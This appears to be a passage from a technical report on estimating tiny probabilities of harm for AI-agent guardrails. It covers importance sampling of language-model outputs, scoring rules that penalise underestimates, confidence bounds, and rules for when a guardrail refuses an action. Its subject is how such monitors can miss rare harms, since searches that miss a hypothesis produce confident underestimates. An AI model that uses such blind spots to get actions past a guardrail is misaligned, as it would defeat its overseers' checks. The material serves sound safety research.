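Here s is the share of the copy's texts that contain the event. χ² is the average squared relative error in the copy's proportions among those texts, so it is zero when the copy makes every event text more common by the same factor. Training only to raise s is dangerous because the copy can quickly raise it by repeating a few event texts it has already found. In the experiments, too weak a penalty for departing from the original model caused this repetition, and the estimates were far too low.

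Their remedy adjusts the penalty during training according to the effective sample size (ESS). Once a tenth of the texts in a batch contain the event, they compute the ESS on those texts alone. They strengthen the penalty when the ESS is below 10% of the number of those texts and relax it when the ESS is above that level. If a copy truly met this target and produced the event in 30% of its texts, an estimate from 128 draws would typically be off by about 50%. But Yang and colleagues warn that the ESS cannot show whether the copy covers texts it has not drawn.

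Measurements of χ² are also far too low in most batches when the copy neglects part of the event, so the penalty instead uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the copy's own texts. This divergence is easier to measure, and it discourages the copy from putting too much probability on a few texts. It cannot restore a kind of event text that the training signal leaves out.

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the billing-job problem. They trained a copy to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probabilities of events it had not been trained for. Some of these events also included texts with alternative words, which the copy was not trained to write. The error was smallest for "connect" alone and grew as they added alternatives. It also grew when they required extra words, although the copy still covers those events and only wastes draws on texts that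 lack the extra words.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method, which keeps the original model and moves through its texts with a random chain. Each step cuts a text at a random point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours high-scoring texts. Weights then remove the effect of the score. Yang and colleagues tested the method on five fragments in 10-token texts, with a budget of 1.38 times the computation needed to train a copy and draw 128 texts from it.

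| Fragment | Reference | Modified copy | Random chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| sembly | 1.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains did well on the two more common fragments but never produced the other three. Even for "atten", they produced the fragment only about six times as often as the original model would, while the copy produced it about 15,000 times as often. The chains could still pass the standard convergence check, because it compares chains with one another, and chains that all miss the event give the same result.

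The comparison is limited because the team behind the rival method ran it, with the same settings for every fragment, and because Dorman and colleagues had designed their method to map the whole distribution of a gradual score. The copy's estimates in the table also probably use more than 128 draws, since none of the published hit rates matches a whole number of hits out of 128.

Yang and colleagues also tried copying promising partial texts, using short look-ahead samples to choose which ones to copy. Over ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, this was on average slightly less efficient than ordinary sampling, because the copying left only a few distinct openings. The weighted-ensemble method of Liu and colleagues guards against this loss of variety by sorting partial responses into bins and keeping about the same number in each occupied bin.

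Liu and colleagues sample every token from the original model rather than a modified copy. Their bins depend on the model's internal state, which can hold early signs of how a response will end. They tested the method with small models and large modern ones on several safety tasks, including stories that occasionally turn toxic. They report that it makes the estimates more efficient and reliable. One set of weighted responses also gives an unbiased estimate for any definition of harm, whereas a modified copy may cover one definition well and another badly.

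Their variance formula shows how much the method's accuracy depends on the bins. A bin that holds a share π of the model's probability and receives a share α of the sampled responses contributes π²/α times the remaining uncertainty about which of its responses will end in harm. Suppose one opening in 1,000 is risky and a risky opening leads to harm 1% of the time, so p is one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needs about 10 million responses for an error of 10%. With one pause and two bins that separate risky openings perfectly and each receive half the sampled responses, the method needs about 120,000. If the internal signals put half of the risky openings in the wrong bin, it needs about 10 million, the same as ordinary sampling.

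### Scoring an estimate that is too low

The usual error measure, the squared relative error (p̂/p − 1)², can hide underestimates because it never exceeds 1 for them. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, while one ten times too low scores 0.81. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the estimates for a fragment with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ were the worst in their set, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet they showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling by squared error. Yang and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of p̂/p, which treats a tenfold error the same in both directions, and report its 95th percentile.

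Parulekar and Liu went further and built a scoring rule with an adjustable preference. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−β) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The loss includes a factor of p^(β−2) so that a given relative error produces about the same loss at every p. The exponent β sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. These are the losses for tenfold errors when ε is negligible.

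| β | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a guardrail would not have. The finite version of the loss needs no such adjustment, but its penalty for a zero estimate depends on ε. With β = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, a zero estimate adds about as much loss as ten tenfold errors when p is one in a billion, and as much as more than 1,100 tenfold errors when p is one in 100,000.

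Parulekar and Liu prove that the loss is smallest when the estimate equals the truth, whatever the value of β. But β matters when an estimator is uncertain. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. With β = 2, the best estimate is the average, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the probability a guardrail should use. With β = 1.5, which gives the same penalty for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low, the best estimate is 10⁻⁷, fifty times lower. This symmetric loss therefore rewards an uncertain estimator for underestimating the risk.

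They used the rule to compare four estimators on the benchmark of Wu and Hilton, with 256 tokens whose probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and models of one, two and four layers. Three of the estimators also come from Wu and Hilton. Two of these search for inputs that make the model predict the token and then weight them. The third splits each of the model's internal activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² combinations.

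The fourth is Parulekar and Liu's splitting method. It scores progress by how far the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor, and it draws its starting population from a smooth distribution fitted to real activations. The method therefore estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, and any misfit in that distribution's tails carries through to the result, much as an error in γ would in a guardrail.

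The two searches often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method never gave zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were closest to the truth on average but more scattered. Under the logarithmic error, splitting did better than recombination on all three models. With β = 1.5, it did better on two and about the same on the third. With β = 2 or the Itakura–Saito loss, recombination did better because it mostly overestimated, which is the safer direction.

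The ranking of the methods reversed even though the estimates were the same. On this evidence, the cruder recombination method would be the better choice for a guardrail that must not miss a disaster, though it would cause some needless refusals. That advantage depends on the method continuing to overestimate the probability of harm. Its errors come from treating related quantities as independent, which might not raise the estimate in a different model.

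### How often the estimates were too low

The searches over inputs failed worst, giving estimates of zero. The splitting method failed less often, but its estimates could still be far too low. This happened with some estimates on random strings of hexadecimal characters, and Parulekar and Liu attribute it to a poor fit in the tails of the activation distribution. Across tokens, the estimators' errors had a standard deviation of between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. Repeated runs on the same token varied much less, so rerunning an estimate would mostly have reproduced the same error.

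In Yang and colleagues' comparison of five fragments, the modified copy's estimates were 11%, 21% and 35% too low for three fragments, 36% too high for one and almost exact for the other. Errors of that size would rarely change a guardrail's decision.

Errors were much larger with smaller samples. For the 60 GPT-2 Small fragments with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the average 95th-percentile error at 128 draws was 1.17 orders of magnitude, so about one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of about 15 or more. The training target implies a typical error of only 50%. Either the copies missed the target, or they met it only on the texts they drew.

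The 95th-percentile error does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but because the method is unbiased, its estimates must average to the true probability. Suppose a fragment's 95th-percentile error is exactly a factor of 15. If the worst 5% of its estimates were all 15 times too high, they would contribute three quarters of the average, and the other 95% would have to average about a quarter of the true probability. If the worst 5% were all too low, one run in 20 would give an estimate below a fifteenth of the true probability.

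## Confidence bounds: showing danger and showing safety

The estimates of an unbiased method average to the true probability, so runs that greatly overestimate it must be rare. If a quarter of all runs gave estimates ten times too high, those runs alone would bring the average to at least 2.5 times the truth. The other runs could not offset this, because weights and harm scores are never negative. So at most one run in ten can be at least ten times too high. Underestimates have no matching limit, which makes it much easier to show that an action is dangerous than to show that it is safe.

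### A high estimate is evidence of danger

The general form of this argument is Markov's inequality. For any a above 1,

P(p̂ ≥ a × p) ≤ 1/a

If the guardrail divides its estimate by a, the result is therefore a lower confidence bound, a number that is below p in at least 1 − 1/a of runs. For an estimate of 0.02, the bound is 0.002 at 90% confidence (a = 10) and 0.001 at 95% (a = 20).

The bound holds for any number of draws, even if the weights have infinite variance. Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, used it to bound quantities like Z in networks of linked variables. They chose it because the usual guarantees need a number of samples inversely proportional to the probability being estimated. Their method doesn't guarantee that the bound is close to the true value.

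In the three-group example, a run of 100 draws that finds one billing-job hypothesis gives an estimate of 0.091, so the 90% lower bound is 0.0091, just under the true 0.01. Only runs that find two or more, about half a per cent of all runs, give a bound above the true value. The nine runs in ten that miss the billing job give a bound of 0.0001, which is correct but too low to be much use.

The same reasoning applies to annealing and to splitting with fixed levels, since both give unbiased estimates that are never negative. Some of the earlier failures come close to the limit set by Markov's inequality. In Bréhier and colleagues' simulation, about four runs in 10,000 overestimated the probability by a factor of about 2,000, and the limit for that factor is five in 10,000.

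When the weights are even, Markov's inequality wastes most of the evidence. In the first hospital example, 1,000 draws estimate p at one in a million with an error of about 3%, yet the 90% bound is one in ten million. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, proved that a sharper test is valid at every sample size, which other statisticians had conjectured in 2003. To test whether p could be as low as some trial value p₀, the guardrail divides each product of normalised weight and harm score by p₀ and calls the result xᵢ. It then finds the largest value of

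Π (1 − t + t xᵢ), for t between 0 and 1

If that value is 10 or more, p is above p₀ at 90% confidence. The lower bound is the largest p₀ that the test rules out. In the hospital example, it is about 0.93 in a million if exactly half the draws are harmful, which is nine times the bound from Markov's inequality.

The sharper test gives a weaker bound than Markov's inequality when a single draw supplies nearly all the evidence. For the run with one billing-job hypothesis, the test's bound is about 0.0044, half of Markov's. A designer has to choose the method before seeing the weights, because taking the better of two bounds afterwards generally voids the guarantee. Zhu and Duchi prove an exception for their test and one other.

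### Why the bound fails for SNIS

Markov's inequality requires an estimate whose average is no higher than p, but the average of an SNIS estimate can be far higher. In 37% of runs, the earlier proposal that rarely draws a harmless hypothesis gives an estimate of 1, although p is one in a million. Dividing by 20 in those runs would give a lower bound on p of 0.05, with a stated confidence of 95%.

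SNIS divides A, the average of r·h, by B, the average of r. Markov's inequality limits how often A is too high, but the ratio is also too high whenever B is too low, so a valid bound has to control both. If B falls below one half with probability η, the SNIS estimate exceeds 2a × p with probability at most 1/a + η, so the guardrail divides by 2a instead of a. *Generalizing self-normalized importance sampling with couplings* (2024) splits the error in the same way, with a separate term for the chance that the denominator is less than half its proper size.

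The size of η depends on how well the search covers the harmless hypotheses. With a half-and-half mixture whose harmless weights are all about 2, B falls below one half only if fewer than 25 of 100 draws are harmless, which happens in fewer than one in a million runs. In the reversed example, where the search usually misses the largest harmless group, η is about 0.9. A high SNIS estimate is therefore evidence of danger only if the search covers the harmless hypotheses well.

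Using separate proposals for the two sums does not avoid this. Since p = Σγh / Z, a lower bound on p needs a lower bound on Σγh and an upper bound on Z, and Markov's inequality gives only the first. Because the prior sums to 1, Z cannot exceed the highest likelihood that any hypothesis gives the data, but that bound will usually be far too loose to help.

### A low estimate is not evidence of safety

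An upper bound on p would have to hold in, say, 95% of runs whatever the weights are. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) showed that no useful method gives such a bound for the mean of an unrestricted distribution. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) works through the case relevant here, where the values are never negative.

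For the proof, suppose a method turns 1,000 products of weight and harm score into an upper bound U that is at least as large as the true mean in 95% of runs, whatever the distribution of the products. Let F be a distribution whose products are all close to zero. Let G match F, except that each draw has a one in a billion chance of giving an enormous value M. A run of 1,000 draws from G has a 99.9999% chance of not containing M, in which case it looks just like a run from F. But the mean of G is at least M divided by a billion, and M can be arbitrarily large.

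For the method to be valid under G, U must exceed that mean in 95% of runs. Nearly all of those runs could equally have come from F, so U must be that large under F too. Since M has no limit, a valid U must be infinite about 95% of the time, even when every product in the sample is tiny. Zhu and Duchi show the same result for tests: if a test of a one-sided claim about the mean rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time for every distribution, it also rejects a false claim at most 5% of the time, so it is no better at detecting false claims than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

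A guardrail's p cannot exceed 1, which helps slightly, but the same construction works below 1. If 1% of the posterior in the three-group example moves from the benign group to a new kind of accident that the search draws with probability one in a billion, the new group has a normalised weight of 10 million and p doubles to 0.02. A run of 100 draws almost never contains the new accident, and the only other sign is that the benign weights fall from 1.98 to 1.96.

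Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, considers every distribution that fits the sample reasonably well and reports the smallest value of the quantity of interest among them. For the harm probability, this smallest value is informative because hypotheses that the search has found must have some probability. The largest value is uninformative because some distribution that fits the sample always has a great deal of harm where the search has not looked. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, make the same point about estimating Z. A lower bound only requires finding regions with a lot of probability, but an upper bound requires showing that there are no others.

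### What an upper bound costs

Upper bounds become possible once something limits the weights. Suppose that no harmful hypothesis has a normalised weight above W, and that some group of harmful hypotheses holds a share ε of the posterior. Each member's proposal probability is its posterior probability divided by its weight, so the search draws from the group with probability at least ε/W. The chance that n draws all miss it is at most

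(1 − ε/W)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nε/W)

This is 5% or less when n is at least ln(20) × W/ε, which is about 3W/ε. So that many draws without a member of the group rule it out at 95% confidence.

In ordinary sampling every weight is 1, and the formula reduces to the rule of three that medical statisticians use. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability is at most 3/n at 95% confidence. The table gives the number of draws for ε = 0.000001.

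| Largest normalised weight of a harmful hypothesis, W | Example | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The search in the three-group example | 27 million |
| 2 | Half the draws from the posterior | 6 million |
| 1 | Ordinary sampling | 3 million |
| 0.001 | A search that over-samples every harmful hypothesis at least 1,000-fold | 3,000 |
| 0.000002 | The database search in the first hospital example | 6 |

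The three-group search draws harmful hypotheses half the time, yet it needs nine times as many draws as ordinary sampling to rule out a harm that has not appeared in the sample. Beh and colleagues prove a related result for estimation. If a proposal draws the event much less often than the original distribution does, then at some sample sizes ordinary sampling is accurate and sampling from the proposal is not.

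The rule applies to a group named in advance, such as billing accidents. Ruling out every unseen kind of accident at once takes more draws, because each kind is another chance to be wrong. *CITE* (2026), on checking how consistently language models answer, gives a bound that covers all unseen categories together. By that bound, with a 5% chance of error, ordinary sampling would need about 17 million draws to rule out every unseen category with a probability of one in a million or more, compared with 3 million for a single category named in advance.

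Most of the saving at W = 0.001 comes from the guarantee that no harmful r exceeds 0.001, rather than from the search. The harm probability p is the average of r·h over the search's draws, so the guarantee bounds p at 0.001 before any sampling. The 3,000 draws lower that bound only by the remaining factor of 1,000, and ordinary sampling would need as many draws for the same reduction.

The promise therefore has to come from outside the sample, for example from the prior. Suppose the hypotheses in which records are lost have a total prior probability of 0.00001, and the likelihood of the evidence under each of them is at most 100 times its average over the prior. A search that draws only these hypotheses, in proportion to their prior probabilities, then has W = 0.001. This requires knowing the total prior probability of harm and having a sampler that follows the prior exactly among the harmful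 hypotheses, which is hard to achieve with a language model that writes hypotheses.

The largest weight in the sample is no substitute for W. In most runs of the three-group example, every harmful draw has a weight of 0.002. A guardrail that used this as W after 100 draws would calculate that the probability of unseen harm is at most 3 × 0.002/100, or 0.00006, but the billing job has 150 times that probability. A defensive mixture guarantees a limit on the weights, but never one below 1, so it protects against gaps in the search without reducing the number of draws needed to show safety.

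A guarantee that covers only some accidents supports safety claims about only those accidents. If a designer can show that the search samples every accident on a list at least 1,000 times as often as the posterior does, then 3,000 draws containing none of the listed accidents can bound the probability of each at one in a million. Getting the same bound for an accident not on the list still takes 3 million draws from the posterior.

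### Intervals for weighted estimates

Most software reports a normal interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval assumes that the average of many independent terms follows a bell curve, which is true in the limit if the variance is finite. With skewed weights, the sample may have to be very large before the bell curve is a good approximation, and Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance within a sample to judge whether a run has converged.

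In the three-group example, a normal interval that should contain p 95% of the time contains it in about 10% of runs at 100 draws, 59% at 900 and 94% at 9,000. Even at 9,000 draws, nearly all the intervals that miss p lie below it. The interval is also poor at showing danger. When a run of 100 draws finds one billing-job hypothesis, the interval extends from about −0.09 to 0.27, which includes zero, whereas Markov's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.0091.

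For ordinary yes-or-no draws, the Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact alternative based on the binomial distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers it for the probability that a language model produces harmful output. The lower bound is often zero when the event is rare. The upper bound is always valid, and after n draws without harm it is the rule of three (or about 3.7/n if the interval allows for error on both sides). So ordinary sampling can show that p isn't large but gives almost no evidence that it is above zero, while a harm search does the reverse. Ordinary sampling takes little compute, so a guardrail can run both.

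If the weights have a known maximum, an empirical Bernstein bound can turn weighted draws into an upper bound. It combines the variance in the sample with a penalty for what the sample may have missed:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Here V is the sample variance of the products r·h, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. At 95% confidence the last term is about 8.6W/n, nearly three times what the simple rule for an unseen group gives. In the first hospital example, where W is 0.000002, 1,000 draws give an upper bound of about 1.1 in a million. In the three-group example, where W is 9, 100 draws that miss the billing job give an upper bound of about 0.78, which is valid but too high to be useful. With 9,000 draws the bound is typically about 0.027. The formula needs the true maximum. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) presents a method that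 also needs a known upper limit on the data, and its bound is looser if that limit is looser.

Capping gives previously unbounded weights a maximum, but it also lowers the estimate. An upper bound must therefore add back whatever the cap removed, including the excess weight of hypotheses that never appeared in the sample. A lower bound needs no such correction, because removing weight can only make it more conservative.

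SNIS needs its own bounds. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived one for a different problem, in which a company has a log of decisions by one policy (say, which advert to show) and wants to know how well another would have done. Their lower bound on the new policy's value is, roughly,

B × (SNIS estimate − margin) − √(x/2n)

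and it fails with probability at most 2 exp(−x). The margin measures how much the estimate would change if fresh draws replaced the actual ones, one at a time. B is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the policies diverge, and the last term allows for chance in which situations the log happened to contain.

In a test on 10,000 simulated decisions, with an effective sample size of 655, the bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions, as it should be, though by a clear margin. A rival interval, valid only in the limit of large samples, was close to the true value on average but missed it more often than its stated error rate when that rate was set low. In a second simulated test, a simpler bound based on the variance of the weights could not select any policy with up to 20,000 samples.

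The method does not transfer easily to a harm guardrail. It computes the margin and B from the distribution of the weights, which the company knows because it can evaluate both policies on every possible action. A guardrail has weights only for the hypotheses it has drawn. The proof also assumes that exactly one action is right in each situation. The margin is at least about √(12/n) at 95% confidence, which is 0.035 for 10,000 draws. To give a useful bound on a probability of one in a million, the method would need more than 10 trillion draws.

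The direction of the bound also differs. A company choosing a policy cautiously uses a lower bound on reward, whereas a guardrail may refuse based on an upper bound on the probability of harm. Kuzborskij and colleagues say that their inequality is symmetrical and should in principle allow an upper bound, but they don't derive one. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives two-sided guarantees for SNIS, even when the variance of the weights is infinite. These guarantees require a limit on how far the target can diverge from the proposal, which is another assumption about coverage that the draws cannot confirm.

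### Bounds from annealing in both directions

Markov's inequality can give an upper bound on Z if the guardrail has an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. Such an estimate is rarely much too high, so its reciprocal is rarely much too low as an estimate of Z. Grosse and colleagues get an unbiased estimate of 1/Z by running annealed importance sampling backwards. The usual run ends at the posterior and gives an unbiased estimate of Z. They instead start from a posterior draw and go through the same steps in the opposite order.

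The forward estimate is too high by more than a factor of 20 less than 5% of the time, and the reverse estimate is too low by more than that factor less than 5% of the time. The two estimates get closer as intermediate steps are added, and Grosse and colleagues treat the value as known once they agree to within a factor of about 2.7. A single reverse jump is the harmonic mean estimator, which statisticians have long criticised, and its bounds can be extremely loose.

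A guardrail that needs an upper bound on p would run forwards for Z and backwards for Σγh. The reverse run has to start from an exact draw from the harm-conditional posterior, because the reciprocal estimate is unbiased only if the starting points have the right probabilities. Suppose that, in the three-group example, the starting points come from the harm search and are all database hypotheses. With a single jump in each direction, the forward run usually estimates p at 0.001 and the reverse run gives an "upper" figure of 0.002. The two figures agree to within a factor of two, but both are below the true value of 0.01. With many exact starting points, nine in ten of them billing-job hypotheses, the reverse figure would settle at about 0.02, which is above the true value.

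Exact draws are available when the evidence is simulated. If a developer draws a hypothesis from the prior and generates data from it, that hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior given those data. Restricting the first step to harmful hypotheses gives exact draws from the harm-conditional posterior. The developer could then test an estimator on artificial server logs for which the bounds are reliable. The gap between the two bounds also limits how far the annealed samples can be from their target, so the developer can use the same test to evaluate the sampler.

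Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real evidence. Simulated evidence is also a biased test for a guardrail, because the developer generates the logs from hypotheses in which the danger is real, so the logs tend to contain signs of it. The hard cases for a guardrail are those in which the logs contain almost no signs of danger, so a harmful hypothesis survives with only a millionth of the posterior.

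## How estimator error should enter the decision to act or refuse

The guardrail has to allow or refuse the action, whatever estimates and bounds the draws produce. So far we have taken the refusal threshold as given. Choosing the threshold, and what to compare with it, requires weighing how bad refusing would be against how bad the harm would be.

### Expected loss

Suppose that refusing to delete the directory costs c, perhaps an hour of an administrator's time, and that losing the patient records would cost L. Refusing costs c for certain. Acting costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

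p < c / L

If losing the records is 200 times as costly as a refusal, the threshold is 0.005.

The draws give the guardrail a probability distribution over p, not its exact value. The expected harm from acting is proportional to p, so the decision depends only on the mean of that distribution. Suppose p is certain to be 0.002, or has an 80% chance of being 0 and a 20% chance of being 0.01. The mean is 0.002 in both cases, so the guardrail should act in both. The uncertainty in the second case matters only because it makes further sampling more useful.

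People disagree about whether a risk of a very large loss is worse than its expected loss. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, avoid this dispute by pointing out that on either view the risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. So c/L is the highest threshold a designer could defend, and a risk-averse designer would set a lower one.

Refusing can also be dangerous. For example, an agent that declines to install a security update leaves a vulnerability open. If refusing leads to the same harm with probability p₀, the guardrail should compare p − p₀ with c/L. The log-odds rule in LawZero's 2026 paper also compares acting with abstaining, but Bengio and colleagues state that the rule assumes withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and that other settings need a separate analysis. The same rise in log-odds can add about 90,000 times as much expected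 loss at a probability of 1% as at one in ten million, so no single log-odds threshold corresponds to one value of c/L.

The guardrail needs the expected value of p given the one run it has. This is a different quantity from the estimate, even when the estimator is unbiased, because unbiasedness means only that the estimates average to p over many runs with p held fixed.

In the three-group example, suppose the designer thinks, before any sampling, that there is an even chance that the billing-job group exists. If it does, p is 0.01. If it does not, only the database accidents remain and p is 0.001. The prior and the evidence already settle which is true, but only a complete calculation would reveal it, so the designer is uncertain about the result of a sum. If the group exists, each draw finds it with probability 0.001. After n draws without a billing-job hypothesis, the probability that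 the group exists is

0.999ⁿ / (1 + 0.999ⁿ)

which is 0.475 at 100 draws. The expected p is then 0.001 + 0.475 × 0.009, or about 0.0053. The estimator reports 0.001, a fifth of the threshold, but the guardrail should refuse. A hundred draws have hardly changed the picture, since the expected p was 0.0055 before the first one. It falls below 0.005 at 224 draws, and from then on the guardrail should act. If a billing-job hypothesis turns up at any stage, p is 0.01 and the guardrail should refuse.

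The answer depends heavily on the designer's initial belief, as the table shows for the same threshold.

| Initial chance that the group exists | Expected p after 100 draws without it | Draws without it before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0018 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0053 | 224 |
| 75% | 0.0076 | 1,322 |
| 90% | 0.0090 | 2,420 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4,816 |

A designer could base that belief on an audit. If a slow, independent search of 200 past actions found a neglected group in 100 of them, even odds would be reasonable, though the audit would miss any group that the slow search missed. The number of draws needed also depends on how often the guardrail's search would hit the group if it existed. If the rate were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the guardrail would need about 223,000 draws before acting. Acting after 224 draws relies on the designer's confidence that the guardrail's search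 would hit any neglected group at a rate of at least one in 1,000.

### When more draws are worth their cost

After 100 draws the expected p is only just above the threshold. Sampling more before refusing is useful only if some result would change the decision, and no result of 50 more draws would. The guardrail refuses if they include a billing-job hypothesis, and it also refuses if they don't, because the expected p is still about 0.0052.

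If a thousand more draws find nothing, the guardrail can act, and acting then has a much lower expected loss than refusing. Averaged over both outcomes, these draws reduce the loss by about a quarter compared with refusing. An unlimited number of draws would reduce it by 42%, because they would show for certain whether the group exists.

The best number of draws depends on the loss from each draw, measured here as a fraction of the loss from a refusal. If each draw loses 0.0001, the best number to commit to is about 1,560. Those draws avoid a loss of 0.32 on average and add a loss of 0.16 from sampling. If each draw loses more than about 0.00027, the guardrail should refuse at once. Stopping as soon as a billing-job hypothesis appears makes the loss from sampling somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

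More sampling is also pointless when the decision is already clear. With a threshold of 0.0005, the database accidents alone justify a refusal, and no finding about billing jobs could reverse it. With a threshold of 0.02, the guardrail should act whether or not the group exists. Sampling is most useful when the expected p is near the threshold and the possible values of p lie well to either side of it. The estimate's error bar is a poor guide to whether more sampling would help, because it is narrow in the runs that miss the group.

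### Refusing on an upper bound

A designer who cannot justify any belief about what the search misses could have the system refuse unless an upper confidence bound on p is below the threshold. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio suggested building a confidence interval by Monte Carlo sampling and making a conservative decision, but did not specify how conservative it should be.

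The table compares rules on the three-group example, again with a threshold of 0.005. A safe action has no billing-job group, so its p is 0.001. A dangerous action has the group and a p of 0.01.

| Rule | Draws before a safe action passes | Dangerous actions that pass at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reported estimate with the threshold | 100 (chosen in advance) | 90% |
| Expected loss with even initial odds | 224 | 80% |
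| Rule out the billing-job group at 95% confidence | 2,995 | 5% |
| Empirical Bernstein bound with maximum weight 9 | about 19,500 | almost none |

In this example, letting through 80% of the dangerous actions is less reckless than it may look, because the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. Allowing a dangerous action causes twice as much expected harm as refusing it, so the mistake adds harm equal to one refusal. Refusing a safe action adds harm equal to 0.8 of a refusal, because acting would have caused only 0.2. With even initial odds, the decision rule should therefore guard about equally against both mistakes.

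The expected-loss rule becomes stricter as harm becomes more severe. At a threshold of 0.0011, it needs about 4,490 draws before it allows a safe action, enough to rule out the group at about 99% confidence. At 0.005, it needs 224 draws, which give only 20% confidence. A rule with a fixed 95% level is therefore too lax at the first threshold and too strict at the second.

If its assumptions hold, a 95% upper bound lets through at most 5% of the actions whose p exceeds the threshold, however many such actions there are. The expected-loss rule has no such guarantee. Its choice of 224 draws is right only if about half of the proposed actions are dangerous, and if an attacker sends only dangerous actions, it lets 80% of them through. An upper bound therefore suits a guardrail that faces an unknown or hostile mixture of actions, or one whose operator has promised a regulator a maximum failure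 rate.

The drawback is needless refusals. In the example, a guardrail that uses the Bernstein bound and is limited to 10,000 draws would refuse every safe action, even though the reported estimate for each would be correct. At a threshold of one in a million, a designer without an outside guarantee about coverage would need millions of draws per action.

### Refusing on the most harmful plausible hypothesis

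Averaging over hypotheses works badly if the correct one is in the minority. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper on a Bayesian oracle illustrates this with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, so the others may outvote the correct one. Using the highest prediction of harm instead guarantees an estimate at least as high as the correct member's.

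Real theories are not equally plausible, so the rule has to exclude the far-fetched ones. Write θ* for the true hypothesis. The simplest version selects the hypothesis θ̃ for which π(θ) × h(θ) is largest, and refuses the action if h(θ̃) exceeds the threshold. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data,

h(θ*) ≤ h(θ̃)

The proof takes one line. Once θ* has the highest posterior probability,

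π(θ*) h(θ̃) ≥ π(θ̃) h(θ̃) ≥ π(θ*) h(θ*)

and dividing by π(θ*) gives the result. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the set of hypotheses is countable and no two make identical predictions, and that the true one has a prior above zero. It does not say how much data is enough.

The hospital example shows that, before then, a tiny increase in the estimated danger can turn a refusal into permission. The database link is the only hypothesis with a positive harm score, so it has the largest π × h even though its posterior is one in a million, and the rule refuses. If the expired-logs hypothesis had a harm score of 0.00001 instead of 0, its product would be 0.7 × 0.00001, or seven in a million, which is larger than the link's. The rule would then use a harm score of 0.00001 and allow the deletion.

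The second version drops the assumption of independent data. As data arrive, the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior, 1/π(θ*), never rises on average. By a relative of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the posterior of θ* therefore never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. So a guardrail can rank hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior of θ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is no greater than the highest harm score among the kept hypotheses, at every time and for every action.

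The guarantee covers h(θ*), the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, but not the average p. If the directory really is a link, p can be one in a million while h(θ*) is 1. The rule is also simpler to estimate in one respect, because it doesn't need importance weights. The normalising constant Z cancels from the comparison with α, and the search for harm can be as skewed as its designer likes, since the rule needs only to find a harmful hypothesis and check that it is plausible. If the search misses some of the more plausible hypotheses, the total above a harmful one comes out too small, so the rule is more likely to keep the harmful one and refuse. But if the search misses the harmful hypothesis itself, the rule still permits the action. Bengio likewise says that wrongly believing a harmful hypothesis to be plausible only makes this kind of guardrail overcautious, while missing a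 plausible one can make it confidently wrong. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors warn that approximating the set of kept hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

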